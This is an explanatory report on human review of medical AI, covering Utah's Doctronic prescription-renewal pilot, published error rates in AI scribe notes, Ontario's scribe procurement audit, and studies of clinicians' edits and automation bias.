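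A human reviewer still depends on the record. Suppose Mrs Carter's insurer pays for a newer blood pressure drug only if the patient could not tolerate an ACE inhibitor. Her notes record that she takes ramipril but omit the cough. A careful doctor at the insurance company could read the whole file, ignore the software and still refuse to cover the newer drug.

Indiana's HB 1271, in force since July 2026, also bars health care providers from using AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional reviews them first. An AI scribe can still suggest the billing codes for a visit. A billing professional would normally have only the note to check the claim against, so a claim that matched an inaccurate note would pass.

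### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription, and the software can decide whether the patient should keep taking the drug. State law normally limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with other regulators to relax state rules for a trial. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft".

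The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. The patient also answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the software finds no problem, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

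The list of about 190 drugs includes ramipril. If Mrs Carter requested a renewal after a reminder from her pharmacy, the bottle and the database would both suggest that she takes it. The software is supposed to ask about side effects every time, which could reveal the cough. The chatbot may therefore do better than a doctor who renews the drug from the chart without speaking to her. But if she has not connected the cough with her tablets, she may answer no.

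The agreement reduces the doctors' involvement in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses the referred cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

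The state has since changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately before it can enter phase two, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 patients who mostly took cholesterol drugs could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

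The state told the medical board that phase two reviews would take place "soon after" a prescription is issued, but the agreement sets no deadline. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every case. The agreement lists performance measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score.

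Utah set clearer limits in October 2026 for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams based on photographs of the face. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a first phase in which two physicians review each prescription. To leave this phase, the app must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient who does not qualify for the drug (a "hard stop").

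### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare reported Doctronic's figures for its first five months, which come from phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

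The 91% is the more useful figure. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the software, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Another doctor might have objected to some of the renewals the first one approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from what the software had gathered, so they could miss a symptom it had failed to draw out. The state has started an independent review.

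If those rates held for 1,000 requests in phase two, the software would approve about 720. The first reviewer would have wanted more information about roughly 65 of these, but the prescriptions would already be at the pharmacy. Most of these cases might be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk".

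Physicians considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could save patients unnecessary appointments, but the agreement rate from phase one would not apply to the new version, which would approve cases that the old one referred.

### Approval beforehand or checking afterwards?

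Supporters of the pilot argue that waiting for a doctor can also be risky. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that patients who run out of refills may stop treatment. It also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Asking patients a full set of questions and reviewing the renewal later could be safer than such a brief approval. A later review can still catch a bad renewal and lead to a correction, and a 30-day supply limits how long the mistake lasts.

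The agreement also requires Doctronic to label its renewals as AI-generated and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

The main objection is that reviewing a renewal after it is issued protects future patients better than the current one. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that the drugs Doctronic can renew include blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. If Doctronic renewed a blood thinner for a patient with a new ulcer, a doctor's review the following week might come too late.

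The numbers are also small for detecting rare harm. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval). In phase three, no doctor would review 90–95% of renewals unless a patient, a pharmacist or the software raised a concern, so sampling could reveal a common fault but would miss most individual mistakes.

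Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The only study published at the time came from the company and tested the software's diagnoses in 500 telehealth consultations, not its decisions about whether patients should stay on a drug.

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after the agreement was made. The state refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that the program was already safe because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. That was a fair answer for phase one, but it does not apply to the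 later phases, in which a physician no longer reviews every decision.

The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and two drugs have come off the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Some advocates of AI prescribing think the resistance is mostly economic. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, attributes it to worries about jobs. Doctors and Doctronic both have a financial interest, but that doesn't change the clinical risks, such as an ulcer in a patient taking a blood thinner.

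The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said that doctors still had to approve every renewal. The agreement's first year ended that month, and the state says the office must decide on any continuation. So far, the pilot has tested the software only with a doctor's approval.

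### The federal position

Utah can waive only its own rules. The FDA still regulates medical devices, and federal law still determines which drugs need a prescription. Doctronic considers its software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that software that renews prescriptions meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that reaches a similar conclusion and warns that nothing will happen if the FDA does not act.

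The decision-support exclusion is unlikely to help Doctronic, because it covers only software that advises a health care professional. In phase one, the company can at least argue that the software gives a physician a recommendation. That argument is much weaker in phase two, when the software issues renewals without a physician's approval.

The FDA told the Inquirer that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and the newspaper reported that the agency planned a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A bill in Congress would change federal law to allow AI to prescribe. Delaware, by contrast, has barred any nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a physician or nurse.

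### What triggers review, and what happens without it

| Rule | What triggers review | Who reviews, and when | If nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, patient messages | The clinic wants to send an AI-written clinical message without a disclaimer | A licensed or certified provider, before sending | The clinic must add a disclaimer and contact instructions, or risk action by its regulator |
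| Illinois, therapy | AI drafts a recommendation or treatment plan | A licensed professional, before use | The therapist may not use the draft |
| Maine, therapy | Nothing; treatment decisions belong to people | Not applicable | The ban applies with or without review |
| Arizona, therapy, from 2027 | Nothing; the client must consent to the use of AI | Not applicable | No breach of this rule if the client consented |
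| California, insurance | The insurer decides whether care is medically necessary | A physician or other qualified provider makes the decision | The insurer breaks the law if software alone denies the care |
| Indiana, claims | A provider uses AI to submit a claim | The provider or a billing professional, before submission | The provider may not submit the claim |
| Utah, renewals in phase one | The software recommends a renewal | A licensed physician, before it goes to the pharmacy | The renewal may not go to the pharmacy |
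| Utah, renewals in phases two and three | The software has issued a renewal | Physicians, afterwards; all decisions, then a sample | The patient may already have the drug; the state can end the pilot |

The evidence that would reveal a skipped review varies by state. California's AB 3030 does not require clinics to keep records of their reviews. In Utah, Doctronic must report every month how many decisions physicians reviewed and how often they agreed with them, and the state must audit the company. These reports don't measure the quality of the reviews, so an agreement rate close to 100% would be as hard to interpret as a note with no edits.

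## How often are AI-written notes wrong?

The rules on AI scribes rely on clinicians to correct the drafts, so it matters how many errors the drafts contain. Published error rates differ widely. One team found errors in 70% of draft notes and another in 31%. In a sample of the second team's notes, the rate was 28% or 97%, depending on how strictly the reviewers judged them. All these figures are for uncorrected drafts from scripted, acted or simulated visits.

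### What the tests found

Simulations are a common way to test scribes because the researchers know exactly what everyone said. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident (a doctor in specialist training) read the physician's while one of two popular commercial scribes listened. The residents checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors. Thirteen notes had none, and the other 31 averaged about four each.

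The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. The second more often included irrelevant or misplaced text. The residents had just read the conversation aloud, so they were better placed to notice what was missing than a GP who opens the draft at the end of a morning surgery.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, ran recordings of 14 simulated visits through four commercial scribes and one free one, then compared each note with a list of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up. On average, 26.3% of these facts were wrong or missing. The rate was 46% for the free product and 17% to 23% for the commercial products, which averaged about 21%. Omissions made up 76% of errors.

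Two clinicians also judged how much harm each error could do. The average note contained three errors that could cause moderate to severe harm, though some notes had none and one had 21.

All five products got the same 36% of the facts right and failed on the same 4%. On the other 60%, some products succeeded and others failed. A hospital therefore can't learn much about one scribe from another's mistakes, and a doctor who changes products may have to look for different errors.

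Anderson and colleagues also compared the transcripts with professional transcriptions. The transcripts had about 14 errors per visit, but only a fifth of these reached the note, perhaps because the language model could infer what the speaker meant. A doctor who checked only the transcript, as the authority in New South Wales seems to advise, would spend time on many errors that never reached the note.

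*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) reported a test of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were mock UK GP appointments between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe worked from transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, while the other two worked from the audio. The test produced 565 notes.

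AI models did most of the judging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times and listed 13,678 suspected errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to examine further. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the transcript. Their instructions were to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to do so, and a third model settled disagreements. They confirmed 618 errors in 177 notes, which is the 31.3%. (Many of the 618 are repeats, because different searches found the same mistake. The researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.)

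The researchers work at Composo, a company that makes tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that buyers need careful evaluations. They did not use their own products in the test. They have published their prompts and every confirmed error with the evidence from the transcript, but not the notes or the names of the scribes, so nobody else can check the figure for a particular product.

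Clinicians checked 33 of the 618 errors. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 she saw. The researchers had mixed in 13 suspected errors that the AI models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those to be real errors too. Either the models were too strict or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake, but the sample is too small to tell which.

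### Why published rates differ

Fox and colleagues tested how much the reviewers' standard affected the result by having Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes again, changing only the instruction. The new instruction was to confirm an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Instruction | Who judged | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
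|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Strict | GPT-5.5 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Strict | Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient | Claude Opus 5 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, the model confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors, up from 9.3%. These are percentages of suspected errors, not of notes. The last column gives the rate for notes. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

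Suppose Mrs Carter's GP says "we'll check your blood pressure in a few weeks" and the note reads "BP check in one month". A strict reviewer could defend that wording, but a lenient one might want it changed. The strict rate therefore counts only notes with a mistake that is hard to dispute. It is more useful for judging danger to patients, but it leaves out some real errors. The lenient rate counts notes that a careful reader would want to edit, so it is a better guide to how much editing clinicians would have to do.

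Scribe companies have seen similar effects in their own studies, according to Fox and colleagues. One company's error rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when its researchers counted reasonable clinical inferences as correct. Another company reported errors in 24.4% of notes when a calibrated automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them unaided.

The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a review, by researchers connected with a scribe company, in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. That figure isn't directly comparable with an error in one note out of three. If a note has 20 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. The real share is probably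 lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations. A company could still truthfully advertise a much lower rate than a critic might cite for the same notes.

The effect of the method is clearest for omissions. They made up 23% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, compared with 54% to 83% for Biro and colleagues and 76% for Anderson and colleagues. The AI judges confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions but 24.6% of suspected fabrications. They could easily check whether a statement in the note appeared in the transcript, but people can disagree about whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and the judges had to reject anything open to argument.

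The judges also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which explained 10 of 40 sampled rejections. If a scribe mentions an allergy in the history but leaves the allergy field blank, this method finds no omission, although a colleague who reads only that field will miss the allergy. The true share of omissions is therefore probably higher than 23%. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, 15.4% of them had at least one omission. This is close to the 18% in a 2026 pilot by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed their own drafts. In the companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges given ordinary instructions detected missing content little better than chance.

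The error rate also depends on which consultations are tested. With the same scribes and judges, Fox and colleagues found errors in 43% of the notes from the mock UK appointments but only 28% of those from the US visits. The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a patient's name or sex, or turned "yesterday" into a specific date. Excluding these errors lowers the overall rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

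The scribes in these tests heard only the conversation and had no patient record. The tests therefore did not measure how often scribes copy out-of-date information from the chart, such as Mrs Carter's ramipril, and the published error rates may be too low for scribes connected to a record system.

### Which errors matter most

Clinicians have reported similar mistakes from their own practices. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 comments from 279 physicians. Some comments described invented diagnoses, examination findings and medication advice, and some praised notes that needed little editing. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described drafts that mixed up the people in the room. These accounts show that the errors happen outside simulations, but they do not measure how often.

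| Error | Example | What could happen | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing allergy | Two of five scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy | Someone gives her aspirin | Anderson and colleagues |
| Invented allergy | In a chest-pain visit, the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible and the note records an aspirin allergy | Doctors withhold aspirin during a heart attack | Fox and colleagues |
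| Wrong drug | Ibuprofen for period pain becomes nifedipine, a blood pressure drug | A hospital prescribes a drug she has never taken | Fox and colleagues |
| Wrong dose | "Up to two 500 mg tablets" of paracetamol becomes 500 mg | The patient takes half the intended dose | Fox and colleagues |
| Invented examination | The note of a telephone call describes a rash as an examination finding | A colleague relies on an examination that nobody did | Fox and colleagues |
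| Plan recorded as done | The note lists a heart tracing as performed, but the patient still has to book it | Nobody books it | Fox and colleagues |
| Retracted treatment | The doctor suggests a thumb splint, then changes to a brace, and the note says the splint was applied | The next clinician continues the wrong treatment | Fox and colleagues |
| Wrong person | A spouse's organ transplant appears in the patient's history | Doctors treat the patient as a transplant recipient | *Clinicians' rationale for editing* |

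Medication and allergy errors deserve the most attention. They formed the largest group in the August 2026 test, with 111 of the 618 confirmed errors, and all three products made them. Anderson and colleagues also found medication errors in all five of their scribes. Of the 13 errors that they thought could cause severe harm or death, nine involved omissions and five involved medication. (An error could be both, like the missing aspirin allergy.)

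Only one error was rated as potentially fatal. A simulated patient had pneumonia and sepsis, and the doctor ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic. According to the free scribe's note, the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. The note reads like a sensible plan for a milder case, so a nurse who had not heard the conversation would have no obvious reason to question it.

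Invented examinations are dangerous for a similar reason. When a patient says on the phone that her rash is red and flat, the doctor hears the description but does not see the rash. If the scribe puts her description in the examination section, later readers will give it more weight than it deserves. Two of the three products in the August test did this, in the notes of ten telephone consultations. The researchers did not know how many of the other consultations took place by phone, so they could not calculate a rate.

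Errors involving retracted treatments are harder to classify, because the doctor did say the words but the note records an abandoned idea as a decision. Mrs Carter's GP might say "I'll start you on amlodipine, actually no, let's see your blood pressure first", and the draft might list amlodipine as a new prescription. All 11 confirmed errors of this kind came from one consultation, so the test shows that they can happen with two different products, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

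### Are clinicians' own notes better?

In April 2026 Ashok Reddy and colleagues, mainly from the US Veterans Health Administration, published a direct comparison of notes written by AI scribes and by clinicians. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that they gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, who included physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits.

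The raters scored the notes on a 50-point scale covering ten aspects of quality, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Federal Practitioner reports that the gap was especially large for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points and the scribes' notes 20.3.

A note can lose points for being badly organised even if every fact in it is right, so a quality score doesn't show how many errors a note contains. Raters may also disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency department notes in which two sets of ratings on a version of this scale hardly correlated. The Veterans team reduced that problem by having six raters score each note, according to NEJM Clinician, and the clinicians' notes scored higher every time.

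However, the clinicians in the study wrote their notes from a recording, away from the pressures of a clinic. A GP may normally write a note from memory after seeing ten more patients, so the human notes in the study were probably better than usual. The scribes' drafts were also unedited, whereas doctors are supposed to correct them before use. The comparison is a good reason not to file AI drafts unread, but it does not show that editing a draft produces a worse note than writing one from scratch.

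Few researchers have counted errors in both AI-written and physician-written notes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues), a study by the scribe company Suki, evaluated both for the same visits. Fox and colleagues report that it found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Suki has little reason to exaggerate its own product's hallucinations, but the raters answered a single yes-or-no question, and the 20% rate for physicians is high enough that the raters may have counted things the physicians knew but nobody said aloud.

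*Ambient scribe in general practice* compared scribe notes with notes GPs wrote themselves. The scribe notes were generally longer, but only their sections on signs and the plan contained more substantive information. They recorded fewer details about symptoms. GPs often had to add examination findings by hand because they had not described them aloud in enough detail.

Doctors' own notes also have faults. Some of the physicians in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* thought the scribe prevented mistakes they made when typing and listening at the same time. Fox and colleagues cite research on hospital records in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated. An out-of-date ramipril entry could therefore stay in Mrs Carter's record for years without any AI. Most of the evidence still favours clinicians' notes, but it comes from too few visits to estimate how many more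 errors an unedited AI draft contains.

### Accents, noise and interpreters

Most tests take place in better conditions than a real clinic. Anderson and colleagues put the phone about a foot from the loudspeaker in a quiet room. The Veterans team made some of its five recordings harder. Two visits included speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise, and in another the speakers wore masks. Federal Practitioner reports that the gap between scribes and clinicians was wider for the noisy visit and the masked one, but it does not single out the accented visits. Noise and masks each featured in only one visit, so the researchers could not separate their effects from the difficulty of the medical problem.

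Clinicians interviewed about their edits also blamed accents and unclear sound for wrong words, especially the names of less common drugs. In the general practice study, the quality of the scribe's summaries did not vary with patients' age, background or education, but was lower for patients who switched languages during the visit. Patients may switch to find the right word for a symptom, when an accurate record is especially important.

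AI scribes can also repeat interpreters' mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Spanish-speaking medical students acted out scripted visits in which the interpreter made mistakes. The two scribes tested repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's. The researchers suggest that scribes may handle English better than Spanish or give more weight to what the clinician says.

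In one of the scripted visits, the clinician asked about bright red blood and black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools, though she had never heard the question. A clinician who didn't speak Spanish would find nothing wrong with this line, because it matches the question they asked.

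A scribe that understands both languages can sometimes make up for an interpreter's omission. When an interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one product included it anyway, apparently from the original Spanish. But the study tested only two products, with 20 scripted mistakes and one pair of languages. There is much less evidence about people who speak English as a second language without an interpreter, even though they may be a large share of a clinic's patients.

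### The Ontario audit

Governments also buy scribes or approve them for doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (12 May 2026) examines how the Canadian province approved 20 of them. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the process with advice from the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, which helps doctors use digital tools. Doctors can buy an approved scribe through this arrangement or use one that is not on the list.

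In the first stage, companies declared that their scribes met the requirements, including the ability to produce comprehensive notes. In the second, Supply Ontario scored and tested the scribes. It sent every company the same two simulated recordings of a visit. The companies ran their scribes on the recordings and sent back the notes, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health checked them for mistakes.

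All 20 approved scribes made at least one kind of error:

- Nine invented information. Some added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others recorded that the doctor had found no masses, or that the patient was anxious, when neither had come up.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of them did so in both.

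These figures count scribes, not notes. Twelve of the 20 scribes (60%) got a drug wrong at least once, but this does not mean that 60% of their notes name the wrong drug. A single recording with an easily misheard drug name could have caused most of the scribes to make an error.

The companies also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditors warned that a company could have run the recording several times or changed the text. If any did, the real error rate would be higher than the rate measured in the tests.

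The scoring explains how scribes with these errors won approval. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a company's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved companies averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A company needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for any single criterion, so one that scored zero for accuracy, system security and controls against bias could still have earned up to 437 points. Supply Ontario asked companies to describe how they prevented bias, for example against patients with accents, but did not ask for test results.

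The auditors recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy in future AI purchases, and set minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in the technical evaluation and to require bias test results. It rejected the change in weights, arguing that the existing balance was appropriate once the mandatory requirements were included. It also accepted a recommendation to make companies demonstrate their scribes live, but promised only to "consider" such demonstrations.

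The auditors noted that OntarioMD had told doctors to review the notes, but that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had. They recommended that Supply Ontario make companies add a control that requires this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed and said it would work with the companies to find out whether future contracts could include it. The control would let a hospital see which notes nobody had approved, but it would not prove that anyone had read the approved ones.

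The auditors also held up the UK as an example because NHS England had told organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. That rule did not involve an independent test of the notes, and the MHRA's July guidance has since made it out of date.

One of the two main replies to the audit is that it describes old products. The purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so the companies must have produced their notes before then, probably with 2024 versions of their software. Scribes change quickly, and the current versions may do better on the same recordings. But Fox and colleagues captured most of their notes in August 2026 and still found wrong drugs, missing allergies and invented examinations. Their method differed too much from Ontario's to show whether scribes have improved.

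The other reply is that clinicians check every note, so an error in a draft need not reach the patient. This is a fair objection to treating the audit as a measure of harm, because the evaluators looked only at drafts. It is a weaker defence of the purchasing process, because Supply Ontario was choosing which drafts doctors would have to correct, and the more errors it accepted, the more it relied on doctors to notice them. OntarioMD advises doctors to review the notes, but that does not show that they do, or that they would catch a wrong drug if they did.

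## Do clinicians catch the errors?

Clinicians catch some of the errors in AI-written notes, but the published evidence does not show what share. A trial could measure this directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the clinicians correct, but a search in October 2026 found none that had done so with scribe notes. Researchers have instead studied what doctors change in real drafts and how they respond to faulty AI advice on other tasks, such as reading mammograms.

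### What doctors found in their own drafts

The most useful figures from working clinics come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2026 paper by Taylor and colleagues on a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. They assessed 356 of the drafts in a short online survey, reporting whether the AI had left something out, made something up, wrongly included something from the conversation or shown bias. If it had, they rated the harm the error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

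The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. They rated most of these errors mild or moderate. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained at least one error that the physician rated 4 or 5. The researchers describe the other 94.7% as free from significant errors.

Some doctors would set that threshold lower. The 5.3% excludes errors rated 3, such as a draft that wrongly described the patient as taking methadone, an opioid, and another that confused a drug the patient had stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before. A draft that left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication got a 4. One physician might have given Mrs Carter's ramipril line a 3 and another a 4, and only a 4 would have made it "significant".

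Only the physicians checked the drafts, and nobody compared them with a recording, so the 5.3% covers only the errors that a physician noticed. If a physician had forgotten something the patient said, a draft that omitted it would have passed as correct. But the physicians answered four direct questions in the survey, which the usual approval step does not include, so they may have found more errors than they would in routine use. They had also volunteered to try the technology early, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts the researchers had requested.

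### Why an edit rate does not measure detection

The company that supplied the scribe reported how much the physicians had changed the drafts. It divided the number of words they added, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note. Technical problems limited the data to 960 notes. The median change was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

The 14.9% of notes left unedited were not necessarily unchecked. Many may have needed no correction, since 68% of the drafts in the survey got full marks. Edits to the other 85% don't show that physicians were checking for errors either. Physicians reported an error with a rating above 0 in only 32% of the drafts they assessed. If the two samples are comparable, more than half of all notes had edits but no error that the physician thought could do harm. Those physicians were presumably shortening the text, adding things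 the scribe could not have known or making it sound like their own writing.

The clearest case is the ear, nose and throat specialists, who gave full marks to all 26 drafts they assessed. But in their 21 notes with edit data, the median share of words changed was 34.4%, about four times the 8.3% for family doctors. Individual physicians varied even more, with averages from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Mrs Carter's note shows that a high edit rate does not mean errors were corrected. If the final version is 300 words long, a GP who deletes 27 words about her knee but leaves the ramipril entry unchanged has an edit rate of 9%, the same as the pilot's median. A GP who changes only "ramipril 5 mg once daily" to "ramipril stopped a month ago, cough" makes five word-level edits, a rate of less than 2%. A dashboard that ranked the two by edit rate would place the GP who missed the error above the one who corrected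 it.

Taylor and colleagues did not link the edits to the errors, so the pilot cannot show how many errors the physicians corrected before signing. They plan to compare the company's measure with physicians' own ratings, and suggest tracking heavily edited and unedited notes over time for signs that vigilance is changing. Such tracking is a reasonable use of the data. If a doctor who used to change a tenth of the words starts to change none, either the drafts have improved or the doctor has stopped reading them, and someone can check which.

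### From "likely" to "possibly"

Some edits do show that a clinician read the line. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied hedging words, such as "likely", "possibly" and "may", which signal uncertainty. It compared AI drafts with the final notes for 62,811 pairs of note sections, such as the history or the plan. The notes came from University of California Health, which has piloted two commercial scribes since late 2023.

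Clinicians tended to make sentences less certain when they rewrote them. They added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedges from 3,135. When the changes were classified by direction, 3,440 sections had become less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most common single swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which happened 71 times. Endocrinologists and urologists, however, moved slightly towards certainty on average.

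A GP who changes "osteoarthritis" to "probable osteoarthritis" has read the word and judged it too strong. But about 90% of the sections had no edit of this kind, and the study doesn't show whether those clinicians agreed with the wording or did not read it. It also doesn't show that the drafts were wrong, because Zhou and colleagues had no recordings to compare them with. They cite interviews in which clinicians described hedging partly as legal protection, so a doctor may tell a patient "this is arthritis" and still prefer "probable" in the record.

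The study also found that clinicians deleted 216,199 whole sentences from the drafts and inserted 165,939, or roughly 3.4 deletions and 2.6 insertions per section. The insertions are more relevant here because clinicians can repair an omission only by adding something. The insertion count is an upper limit on repaired omissions and is probably well above the true number, because clinicians may have added test results or standard phrases that nobody spoke aloud, and the software counted a heavily rewritten sentence as one deletion and one insertion.

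### What happens when researchers plant the errors

When researchers plant errors in an experiment, they know how many there are to find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

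| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often by wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced ones got fewer than half of those mammograms right, although they had the image in front of them. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to what they thought was AI advice, not to a product in use.

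*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

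Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who never opened a flawed recommendation could not be misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

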